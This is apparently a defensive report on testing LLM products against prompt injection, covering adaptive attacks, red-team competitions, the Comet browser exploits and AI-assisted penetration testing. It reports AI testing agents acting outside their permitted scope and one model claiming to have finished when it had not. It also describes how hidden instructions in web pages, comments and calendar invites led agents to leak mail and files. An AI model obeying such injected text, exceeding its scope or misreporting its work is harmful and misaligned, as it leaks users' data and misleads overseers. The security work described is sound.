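The arithmetic also holds only if the attacker doesn't adapt. An attacker who studies each failure and changes the next attempt can raise *p* during the attack, and testers can't measure that increase by rerunning old attacks, however many times.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured this effect on twelve published defences. Their attacks repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to improve the next proposals. In one version, a language model wrote the candidates and a second model scored them from 1 to 10. In another, the attacking model was also trained by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case. A third used gradients, which are calculations from inside the target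 model of how each change to the text affects its output.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request after the outside text, or add an optimised safety prompt | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% for all three |
| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
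| Secret knowledge | Run a hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | 95% for one; the other was about as easy to redirect as a model with no defence |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the prompting defences let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, and one of the trained models let through 2%. But one of the secret-knowledge defences let through 76% of attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker had read how it worked.

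The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences. Together they beat every scenario. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. The comparison favours the people because it sets a crowd's combined results against those of one program, but it suggests that automated testing alone will miss attacks.

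Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and many attempts, let the search attack see the filters' confidence scores, and chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. A company therefore shouldn't expect nine in ten real attacks to succeed. The results show that a determined attacker could get past these defences, but not how often one would try. All twelve defences aim to make a model resist attacks or a detector recognise them, so the results provide little evidence about designs that limit what a fooled model can do. The researchers acknowledge that the filters could still stop careless attackers. In their view, an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

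CAISI found a similar gap with a stricter design. Its staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested the attacks on tasks they had held back. The best new attack had a success rate of 81%, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel agency and chat workspace, although they weren't designed for those settings. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on a rough imitation of a product before attacking the real one.

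An attacker can switch between known methods without inventing a new one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested one jailbreak method with three different sets of instructions against Mistral-7B, a small open model. The best set worked on 69% of the forbidden requests, but 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one of the configurations tested. Longer conversations also change the result. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), Cisco tested 15 commercial models and measured attack success rates of 2.2% to 64.9% with single prompts and 7.9% to 88.3% over several turns. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a buyer who compared them on single prompts could choose the wrong one for a chatbot.

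### Two large public competitions

Competitions bring in more attackers than a company could hire. Gray Swan has run two large ones targeting AI agents, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second.

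| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke one of its rules, through a direct or indirect attack | In most scenarios, the agent took a harmful action after an indirect attack and its reply to the user hid this |

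Contestants broke every model in both competitions. In the first, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, which supports using most of a mail assistant's injection tests on incoming mail. The overall average of 12.7% was calculated per user session, and one session can contain many attempts. Dividing the successes by the attempts gives only about 3.4%, so a reader who compared the 12.7% with another test's rate per attempt would badly overestimate the difference.

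The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single attack caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Within ten attacks, the figure approached 100% for most models. Real attackers can also start from proven attacks, so these figures probably show what a prepared attacker could achieve better than the average over all contestants does.

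In the second competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, contestants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the contestants did not run out of new openings. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are out of date.

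Dziemian and colleagues repeated 2,679 successful attacks and found that many failed the second time against the same model. A tester who can't reproduce a colleague's attack on the first try should therefore repeat it many times before closing the report.

When 44 attacks selected from those that had beaten Opus 4.5 were tried on other models, they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. A test set collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost perfect, so testers should look for attacks that have beaten the most resistant models available. Some attacks also needed hardly any adjustment between tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

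Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. This seems too strong. The rates average over beginners and experts, and the researchers note that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. An expert who spent a month on one product might do much better than the average.

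CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not always more resistant to attack, which matches Anthropic's figures.

### Pitfalls that carry over to product tests

Researchers who specialise in these tests often make mistakes too. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, and every paper had at least one. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that affected them. Six of the nine pitfalls matter for product testing. The counts below include papers that a pitfall affected partly or very probably.

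| Pitfall | Papers, out of 72 | How it could happen with the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | 62 | The test report names the model but not the exact version, so nobody knows whether the results still apply |
| Data leakage | 47 | The developer trained the model on the same public attacks that the testers use |
| Surrogate fallacy | 34 | The testers try their attacks on a cheaper model and assume that the customers' model behaves alike |
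| Context truncation | 24 | A long email thread exceeds the amount of text the model can take, and the software cuts part of the prompt |
| Prompt sensitivity | 23 | The testers use a short prompt of their own instead of the product's system prompt |
| Unchecked labels | 15 | A model decides which attacks succeeded, and no person checks a sample |

The other three pitfalls are poisoned training data, models trained on other models' output, and models that rely on irrelevant features of the data. They mostly concern people who train models.

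Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 types of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% against the next, although both versions had the same product name. These models are old, but a company that rents a model today could still see its service become easier or harder to attack without changing its own code.

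Companies that run open models have a similar problem with quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Attacks on one distributor's copy of CodeLlama 7B succeeded 69.5% of the time at 2 bits and 14.3% at 8 bits, but attacks on another distributor's 8-bit copy succeeded 63.3% of the time. For Llama 2, heavy quantization sometimes made attacks less successful. No simple rule predicts the effect, so testers need to test the exact file that customers will use.

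A model's score on a security benchmark may not show how secure a product that uses it will be. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote 100 malicious prompts, ten for each category in OWASP's list. They asked ten models whether each prompt was safe and counted how often the answer contained the word "unsafe". One model recognised all ten injection prompts. This shows that it can label an obvious attack when asked, but not that it would ignore the attack while answering mail. A program that always replied "unsafe" would score 100%, because the set contained no harmless prompts. Supply chain is also one of the ten categories, but no prompt can show whether a product's suppliers are secure.

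Automatic judges add noise to test results. Monteuuis and colleagues had a model judge each jailbreak response up to ten times. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower when all ten verdicts had to be "harmful" than when they used a single verdict. The judge's temperature had an even larger effect. Changing only that temperature from 0 to 1 lowered one attack's success rate under the ten-verdict rule from 86% to 32%.

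The researchers conclude that a single verdict overstates the danger. That is true if most of the disputed responses are harmless, but requiring a unanimous verdict misses harmful ones. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time would be unanimous over ten verdicts only about 60% of the time. The researchers also propose accepting an attack only if it succeeds on every one of several attempts. This is useful for finding dependable attacks, but a security reviewer needs to count attacks that succeed at least once, because a single success can be enough to steal the price. An attack that works half the time succeeds on all ten of ten attempts about 0.1% of the time, but succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time.

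### How to build the test

For the mail assistant, a test that takes account of these results could go like this:

1. The team records the code build, the exact model version, the temperature, the system prompt and the tools. If the supplier offers dated versions of the model, the team pins one, meaning that the product keeps using it until somebody decides to change. The logs should also record which model answered each request, because a fallback can send some requests to an older one.
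2. Testers use a copy of the whole product, with its real client, filters and tools, but with test accounts and invented documents. They include long threads and plenty of ordinary mail.
3. They replace the model with the script of worst tool calls and fix whatever gets through. This step comes early because it is cheap and the repairs last.
4. They run a regression set, a fixed collection of attacks that worked against earlier versions or other products. Each attack runs many times, mostly in fresh conversations.
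5. People who know how the defences work then spend several days developing new attacks, with an automated search to help them. They develop the attacks on some tasks and measure them on others, as CAISI did.
6. Successful new attacks go into the regression set for the next version.

A low rate in step 4 is weak evidence of security, because the developer may have trained the model on similar attacks. The regression set is better for detecting that a new version is worse, but testers need about 770 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. This is often affordable. Irarrázaval's 6,000 emails cost about $500 in model use, or roughly eight cents each, though tasks with many tool calls would cost more.

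Testers should score the harm done, not the wording of the reply. An assistant may say it can't help after saving a draft that contains the invented price, or it may discuss the attack at length and do nothing. Dziemian and colleagues therefore used a program to check for the harmful action in most scenarios, and a model only to judge what the user would see. For the mail assistant, a program can search every draft and outgoing request for the price. It would miss a price written in words or code unless someone had planned for that, so a person should read a sample. People should also check any successes an automated attacker reports. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, one attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which didn't test the defence.

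Testers should report results separately for each kind of harm. In CAISI's test, the 57% average success rate combined attempts to send a harmless email with attempts to steal a user's files. The thefts succeeded less often but would do far more damage, and a single average could hide weaker resistance to theft if resistance to the harmless task improved.

Teams can use several open tools instead of building all this themselves. Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, and teams can add their own tasks to its simulated workplaces, as CAISI did. Inspect is a framework for evaluating models and agents, and CAISI has published a version of AgentDojo that works with it. Gray Swan has released the test environment from its second competition, without most of the attacks, so that teams can try their own. OWASP's AI Testing Guide sets out a method for testing AI systems, which Shahin and Alsmadi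 describe as emphasising adversarial tests, role-playing tricks and injections spread over several turns. The simulated workplaces are good for practice and for comparing models, but they don't contain the product's own permissions, filters or display code.

The report should state who attacked, what they knew and how long they had. For example, it might record that two testers who knew the filter's design spent five days on 40 scenarios, then ran their best email for each scenario 100 times. The price reached an outsider's draft in three scenarios, at rates of 2%, 9% and 64%. From these separate rates, the team can see that one scenario needs a change in permissions before release, which the average of 1.9% across all 40 would obscure. For each of the other 37 scenarios, the team can conclude only that the testers' best email probably works less than 3% of the time, and that someone with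 more than five days might write a better one.

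## Whether a review at release is enough

The testers of the mail assistant had five days to examine it, but attackers have as long as they like after launch, and the product soon changes from the version tested. Security teams therefore disagree about how to divide their effort between a gate, which is a review that a product must pass before release, and testing that continues afterwards.

The best argument for a review before release is that somebody can still stop the launch. A reviewer who finds that a stranger's email can lead the assistant to the negotiating memo can hold the product back until the developers restrict the file search. Once customers rely on that search every day, the maker will be tempted to block the one email and leave the search alone. Fixing a flaw before release also protects every user, as when Meta turned off clickable links in WhatsApp's summaries before anyone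 could click one. Monitoring can't match that, because even an alarm that goes off a minute after the price has leaked is too late to keep it secret.

A review before release also lets reviewers see the whole design. They can read the code, ask the developers why a component exists, and trace data through the product. Outsiders who test the finished product usually have to guess at much of this.

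The argument for continuous testing is that a release review approves one version of a product, which then changes. The maker edits the system prompt, the supplier replaces the model, and a customer connects a new folder. The assistant's input changes every time a stranger sends an email. Attackers also learn from each other's published work, so even an unchanged product can become easier to break.

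### How Microsoft's reviews became continuous

Microsoft faced this problem before language-model products existed. In 2004, it began requiring its developers to follow its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security practices and tools. Its products then came out on what Microsoft calls "an annual or biannual basis", so a final review before each release was practical. Its cloud services now change daily, sometimes several times a day. If a team reviewed such a service once a year, customers would spend nearly all of that year using code that had changed since the review.

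Twenty years after introducing the lifecycle, Microsoft described a version it calls continuous SDL. Tools such as CodeQL, which searches source code for security flaws, send their results to a compliance engine. The engine prompts developers to act when a service falls short of a requirement. It also stores the data behind each decision, so that someone can later check why a service passed. Microsoft also revises the requirements, and in 2023 it added six, retired six and made major updates to 19.

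In pilot deployments of CodeQL, teams resolved 92% of the action items in good time. This suggests that developers will respond to a steady stream of small tasks, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the tool missed. Microsoft acknowledges that some controls may never be fully automated. It has kept the review gate for the most critical cases, and it advises companies to reserve human reviews for their most critical scenarios and assets.

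A code scanner can examine the mail assistant's new "share draft" button, but it won't detect that a rented model has become easier to fool, because the maker's code hasn't changed. In February 2026 Microsoft extended the lifecycle to AI with six areas of work: threat modelling, observability (being able to see what a running system does), protection of the AI's memory, agents' identities and permissions, the publishing of models, and shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft promised practical guidance in the following months, but its announcement didn't specify how quickly a shutdown should work or who should be able to order one.

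Model developers combine old and new tests in a similar way. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked, then ran new rounds of automated attacks.

### Comet before launch

Perplexity's Comet browser is one of the few products for which both a pre-launch review and a series of later findings are public. Its assistant can read the page the user is viewing, search the browsing history, and click and type on websites where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits, hired by Perplexity, tested these features in April 2025, before launch.

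Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes how the testers started with a threat model that divided the product into two trust zones. One was the user's computer, with its cookies, browser profiles and browsing data, and the other was Perplexity's servers, which ran the chats and the agent. The assistant's tools carried data between the two zones, so an attacker who could influence the assistant might use those tools to take private data from any site where the user was logged in.

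The testers then built web pages to try this. In each demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant opened the user's Gmail account and sent the emails to the attacker's server. The testers used four techniques, often in combination:

- The page gave directions for how to summarise it, and the directions led to the user's mail.
- The page presented the harmful steps as a security check.
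- Part of the page imitated instructions from the system.
- Part of the page imitated a message from the user.

One fake system warning contained accidental spelling mistakes, and the attack worked only with them. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and didn't act on it. A developer who had retested only the corrected version would have recorded the flaw as fixed.

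Trail of Bits, which reviewed Perplexity's product before launch, recommended mapping trust boundaries from the start, treating system prompts, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, and giving the agent only the permissions it needs. It also recommended monitoring and validating the AI's input, and building a library of injection techniques to run against the product regularly. So the firm didn't regard its pre-launch review as sufficient. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credited the firm with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch".

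### Comet after launch

On 25 July 2025, after the launch, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, reported another route. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attacker who hides instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asks Comet to summarise the discussion, the assistant looks up the user's email address, requests a one-time login code from Perplexity, reads the code in the user's Gmail, and posts both as a reply to the comment. The attacker can then take over the user's Perplexity account.

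The trigger and the target were the same as in April, but the attacker no longer needed a website. The data also left through a public comment on a popular site, so limiting the agent to well-known sites might not have stopped it. Chaikin and Sahib blamed Comet for passing page text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Trail of Bits had recommended keeping the two separate.

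Perplexity responded quickly, but the repair took several attempts:

- On 27 July it acknowledged the report and put in a first fix.
- On 28 July Brave retested and found the fix incomplete.
- On 13 August Brave's final test suggested that the flaw was gone.
- On 20 August Brave published its findings. It later added that further testing had shown the protection was still incomplete, and that it had reported the problem again.

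More findings followed in October. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn of “CometJacking” Vulnerability in Perplexity’s AI Browser* (2025) summarises work by the security company LayerX, in which a single click on a crafted link made the assistant collect data from connected services such as mail and calendars. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, hid instructions in an image as barely visible text. If the user took a screenshot and asked about it, the assistant could follow the hidden instructions. The researchers couldn't tell how Comet extracted the text because its code isn't public, but a reviewer working for Perplexity could have asked.

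On 22 October the security company Zenity reported an attack that began with a calendar invitation. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, a user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting. Instructions far down in the invitation sent the assistant to an outside website, which led it to open files on the user's computer and send out their contents. In one version Comet warned the user after the data had left, and in another it gave no warning.

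Perplexity classified the flaw as critical. Zenity's timeline in *PerplexedBrowser*, reposted by Khushal, dates the first fix to 23 January 2026 and Zenity's discovery of a bypass to 27 January. The bypass used a modified file path, according to TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. Perplexity then changed the browser's code to block the agent's access to local files, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February, 114 days after the first report, that this worked.

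The last fix is the most reassuring in this history because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. It took two attempts, but testers could check the block directly by trying different paths to a file. The block covers only local files, so an injected instruction might still lead the assistant to misuse a mail account. Comet can't block access to mail altogether without losing one of its main uses.

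### What the Comet case leaves open

The case is strong evidence that passing a review before launch, even one by a capable firm, doesn't mean that outsiders will find nothing serious. It is much weaker evidence about why they succeeded. Trail of Bits hasn't published the audit's full scope, how long it lasted, or which features the testers had access to. At least four explanations fit the public facts about Brave's first finding:

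- The testers never examined that route.
- They examined it and missed the flaw.
- They reported the underlying weakness, and Perplexity's repair covered only some forms of it.
- Perplexity changed the product between April and July and opened the route again.

Each explanation would call for a different remedy, such as a wider scope, more time, better retests or a review after each change. The third is plausible because Brave's diagnosis is similar to the earlier recommendation, but only Perplexity and its testers could confirm it.

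The case also can't show that the pre-release review failed. Without the audit, Comet might have launched with all four April techniques working, and attackers might have used them before anyone at Perplexity noticed. Nobody can count the thefts the audit prevented. The later findings are demonstrations by researchers, and none of the reports establishes that a criminal used these attacks against Comet's users.

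The Comet case is also mixed evidence for continuous testing. Polley said that the firm's threat modelling "now informs our ongoing security testing", so Perplexity apparently had its own testing programme, yet outsiders kept finding new attack routes for months. Comet was new and much discussed, which probably drew more researchers than a typical product would. A less famous product with the same flaws might have had none reported publicly.

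Chaikin and Sahib came to regard indirect prompt injection as a systemic problem of AI browsers after finding a similar flaw in another browser, Fellou. If they are right, more testing will keep finding new variants until makers change what the agent can do. Chaikin and Sahib proposed separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. The review before release is the best time to make these changes, because they affect the design of the whole product.

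### How AI changes the attacker's pace

Reviewers often accept a weakness because exploiting it would take great skill or effort, but that reason is quickly becoming weaker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models, without human help, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in.

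The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

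The tests show that a long chain of difficult steps may no longer be expensive. A reviewer who rated a flaw low because an attack would take an expert weeks should therefore put an expiry date on that rating, and on any risk acceptance that depends on it. The tests don't show that an OpenAI customer could carry out the same attack on a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start.

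A year between reviews is probably too long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. At this rate, task length would grow about sixfold between annual reviews, and newer models have already exceeded the projection.

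Reviewers also can't rely for long on leading companies' safeguards, because attackers can run open-weight models on their own machines. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's internal cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability.

Models are also getting better at finding previously unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither solved any in the top category. In early November the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that large vendors were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,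 warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Even so, outside libraries with no known flaws on launch day may have some within a month, so they have to be checked continuously.

Three weeks later the NCSC warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

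Supporters of the gate can use this warning to argue that a forgotten key or an unprotected interface is just what a release review should catch. Supporters of continuous testing can reply that someone may leave a key exposed the day after the review. Attackers might once have overlooked that key for years, but the NCSC says they can now find it in minutes. The reply matters more for planning, because an attacker may find a mistake made between reviews before the next review takes place.

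KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after AISI published its results on 1 December, the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. A strict release review can delay those patches. If every change needs a week of human review, a known flaw stays open for that week. A team therefore needs automatic tests good enough to clear an urgent patch, with a fuller review afterwards.

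### Language models as testers

Reviewers can use the same models. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers and paired them, mainly by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use the coding agent Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

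Experts checked the results and gave each finding from 1 point (informational) to 8 (critical).

| Measure | Testers with a model | Testers without | The agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

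In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the model had more findings and a higher score. These testers averaged 9.4 high or critical findings, against 4.1 for the others. For a company that pays for testing by the day, this is a strong reason to let testers use a model.

There is still reason to keep the human testers. The best individual score, 158, came from someone working without a model, and that group made 16 distinct findings that the other group missed, including one rated critical and ten rated high. The agent working alone found many problems but never got past the outer part of the network. Yu and colleagues also observed that testers with the same model tended to follow similar paths. Five testers using the same model may therefore give a company far fewer than five independent opinions, so it would make sense to vary the models and have someone start without one.

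The out-of-scope actions are the most worrying result. Four testers accounted for 87% of them, but most of the other testers with a model also went out of scope at least once. In a real review of the mail assistant, a tester who did this could attack a customer's mail server without the customer's consent. AISI has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation.

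A rule in the prompt is no more dependable for a testing agent than for the mail assistant. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, therefore want ordinary software between the agent and its target to enforce the test's scope. Reviewers should require this before they let an agent test a live service.

The study is a limited guide to reviews of model-backed products. Its target was an ordinary company network, and one run can't show what the agent usually achieves alone. The researchers also chose their model partly because it rarely refused authorised work. AISI's results suggest that a stronger model might well have reached the internal network.

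*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) examined how much an agent's results vary when the target stays the same. Four older models each made 100 attempts on a server with three deliberately weak services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open model qwen2.5-coder in 25. Claude's remaining 39 runs ended early because its provider's service was overloaded, so its total is a poor measure of its skill. Qwen2.5-coder often reported that it had finished when it hadn't.

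One clean report from an AI tester is therefore weak evidence, even about well-known flaws. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds 85% of the time needs two runs for at least a 95% chance of succeeding once or more, and a model that succeeds 25% of the time needs 11. Erdem's target was also easier than a real product, because the prompt named the tools and the stages of the attack, and the controlling program nudged models that got stuck. So a team should plant a few flaws in a copy of its own product and measure how often its tester finds them.

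In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in 100 runs, so an alarm that looks for one fixed sequence of steps would miss most of them. The first successful break-in typically came within 15 to 30 seconds, too fast for a person to read an alert and respond, so the first response has to be automatic.

An agent can also lose track of its own evidence during a long test. Noumi and colleagues built a testing platform whose final report once described files that the agent had never opened. By their calculation, a model that can hold 200,000 tokens starts to lose early evidence before the seventh phase of a test is complete, if its standing instructions take up 12,000 tokens and each phase adds 28,000. Passing on a 1,500-token summary of each phase would let the model keep track of about nineteen times as many phases. These figures are predictions from a formula, not measurements,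 but they are a good reason to store the raw evidence separately and have a person check the report against it.

They also warn against recording an attempt as "attack failed" when the scoring program couldn't evaluate the result. They think this happens most with evasive and severe responses, which makes the product look safer than it is. A continuous test that produces thousands of results should count these cases separately and send a sample to a person for review.

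### Controls after release

Tests find weaknesses, but a company also needs to detect and limit attacks. For the mail assistant, this starts with a log that links each draft to the model version, the system prompt, the emails and files in the prompt, and every tool call. An investigator who has found one malicious email can then list all the drafts it may have influenced. The log can hold identifiers instead of the full text.

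Alerts work best on behaviour that attackers find hard to avoid. Zenity's researchers tested versions of their invitation on their own accounts until it worked reliably. By then, one attempt on a real target would have been enough. They call this testing noisy and a good opportunity to spot attackers. The maker of a mail assistant could look for a new account that keeps receiving slightly different versions of one email, each followed by a file search. The NCSC also finds today's automated attacks easy to detect, but thinks later tools may be harder to detect.

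An alert is too late for an action that nobody can undo. Comet's warning, for example, came after the data had left. The product should hold any irreversible action until it passes a check, and use alerts for patterns that become visible only over many requests.

The team also needs a way to switch off one tool without taking down the whole product. The switch belongs in the server, which then blocks every call to that tool, whatever the model outputs. If an attack uses the file search, the team can switch the search off and the assistant can still draft replies from the email alone. Someone on duty at night must have the authority to use the switch, because waiting until morning for a manager's approval could do more harm than a few hours of weaker drafts.

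Rolling back means returning to an earlier model or system prompt. It helps when an update has made the product easier to attack, as long as the supplier still offers the old model and the team kept the prompt that went with it. It doesn't help if the same email attack works on the old model, and it doesn't remove false information that an attack has put in the assistant's memory. The team should run its injection tests on the old version before switching, since that version may have known weaknesses.

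Every fix needs a retest by someone who tries to get round it. Brave found the first Comet fix incomplete within a day, and Zenity found its bypass four days after Perplexity issued the fix. The tester should repeat the original attack exactly as first written, including any spelling mistakes, and try new wordings and other routes to the same data. The tester should also try legitimate requests, such as accepting an ordinary calendar invitation.

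Suppose an alert shows that the assistant has put figures from internal files into drafts to an unknown sender. The response could run as follows:

1. The server automatically holds the affected drafts and suspends the file search for those accounts.
2. The person on duty confirms that the alert is real and, if other customers may be affected, switches off the search for everyone.
3. The team saves the relevant logs and emails before routine deletion removes them.
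4. Investigators search for other drafts that used the same email or similar ones, and find out which of them users have already sent.
5. The company replaces any keys that appeared in the files and tells the affected customers what left and when.
6. Developers change the permissions or the code, and testers try to get round the change.
7. The team restores the search to a small group of accounts first, watches the logs, and adds the attack to its regression set.

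A release review can test most of this before a real incident. The reviewers can send the malicious email to a test account without warning the people on duty, then time each step of the response. If the team needs four hours to find the switch for the file search, the reviewers can report the delay and the developers can fix the problem before launch.

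## What counts as a vulnerability, and who must fix and report it

A company fixes what a reviewer finds only if somebody there accepts the finding as a defect. People who agree on how an attack works can still disagree about whether it exposes a defect. If the mail assistant's developers class the leaked price as a vulnerability, they assign it a severity, a deadline and an owner, and someone must sign a risk acceptance before the product ships without a repair. If they class it as normal model behaviour, they may just add it to a list of known limitations, with no deadline or owner.

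Reviewers therefore need the criteria before they start testing. NetSPI, a testing company that worked with Microsoft on a framework for its AI products, says in a customer story that Microsoft had published categories of AI vulnerability but had no standard to test against. Without one, testers could not have set a scope or gauged severity consistently.

### A model limitation or a product vulnerability

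Some practitioners count a successful injection as a vulnerability only when it crosses a security boundary, for example by reaching another person's data or acting with another person's authority. Otherwise they regard it as a limitation of language models, because models are meant to follow instructions and an injection that only changes an answer has not yet compromised anything. This distinction also keeps issue trackers manageable, since a team could never clear a tracker with a separate entry for every phrasing of an injection.

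Others hold that a product is vulnerable if a stranger can steer it into leaking data, whatever the cause. The same price leaks from the manager's employer whether the fault lies in the model's weights or in the server's code. The model's supplier may be unable to remove the weakness, but the product's maker chose to connect that model to private files and strangers' mail.

The two camps would probably agree about the email with the hidden line, because it gives one party's data to another. They disagree about injections that haven't yet harmed anyone, such as a document that makes an assistant reveal its system prompt. One side sees no reason to set a deadline for an injection that doesn't enable a further attack, while the other thinks someone may later use it as a step in an attack like EchoLeak.

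Defining a vulnerability by the product's own security rules favours the boundary test. But the maker writes those rules, so a maker that never promised to stop strangers' emails from steering its assistant could call almost any prompt injection expected behaviour. Reviewers can prevent this by first getting the maker's promises in writing, as NCC Group did with Meta's seven assurances.

### The rules of four companies

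Microsoft (2023) introduced its AI classification as an update to its "bug bar", the guide its staff use to rate reported flaws. In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains. An injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click at least once. Microsoft also rates getting the service to reveal another user's confidential input as Important, but doesn't count extracting the system prompt as a vulnerability. It decides whether reports of harmful or false content are in scope for investigation, but doesn't give them a severity rating.

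Whether a leak is Critical or Important depends on what counts as interaction. In EchoLeak, the employee had to ask Copilot a question, yet people generally describe the attack as zero-click. If the same reading applied to the mail assistant, the manager's request for a draft wouldn't count as interaction but her decision to send it would, so the leak would be Important. If the assistant could send mail without approval, the same email could cause a Critical leak.

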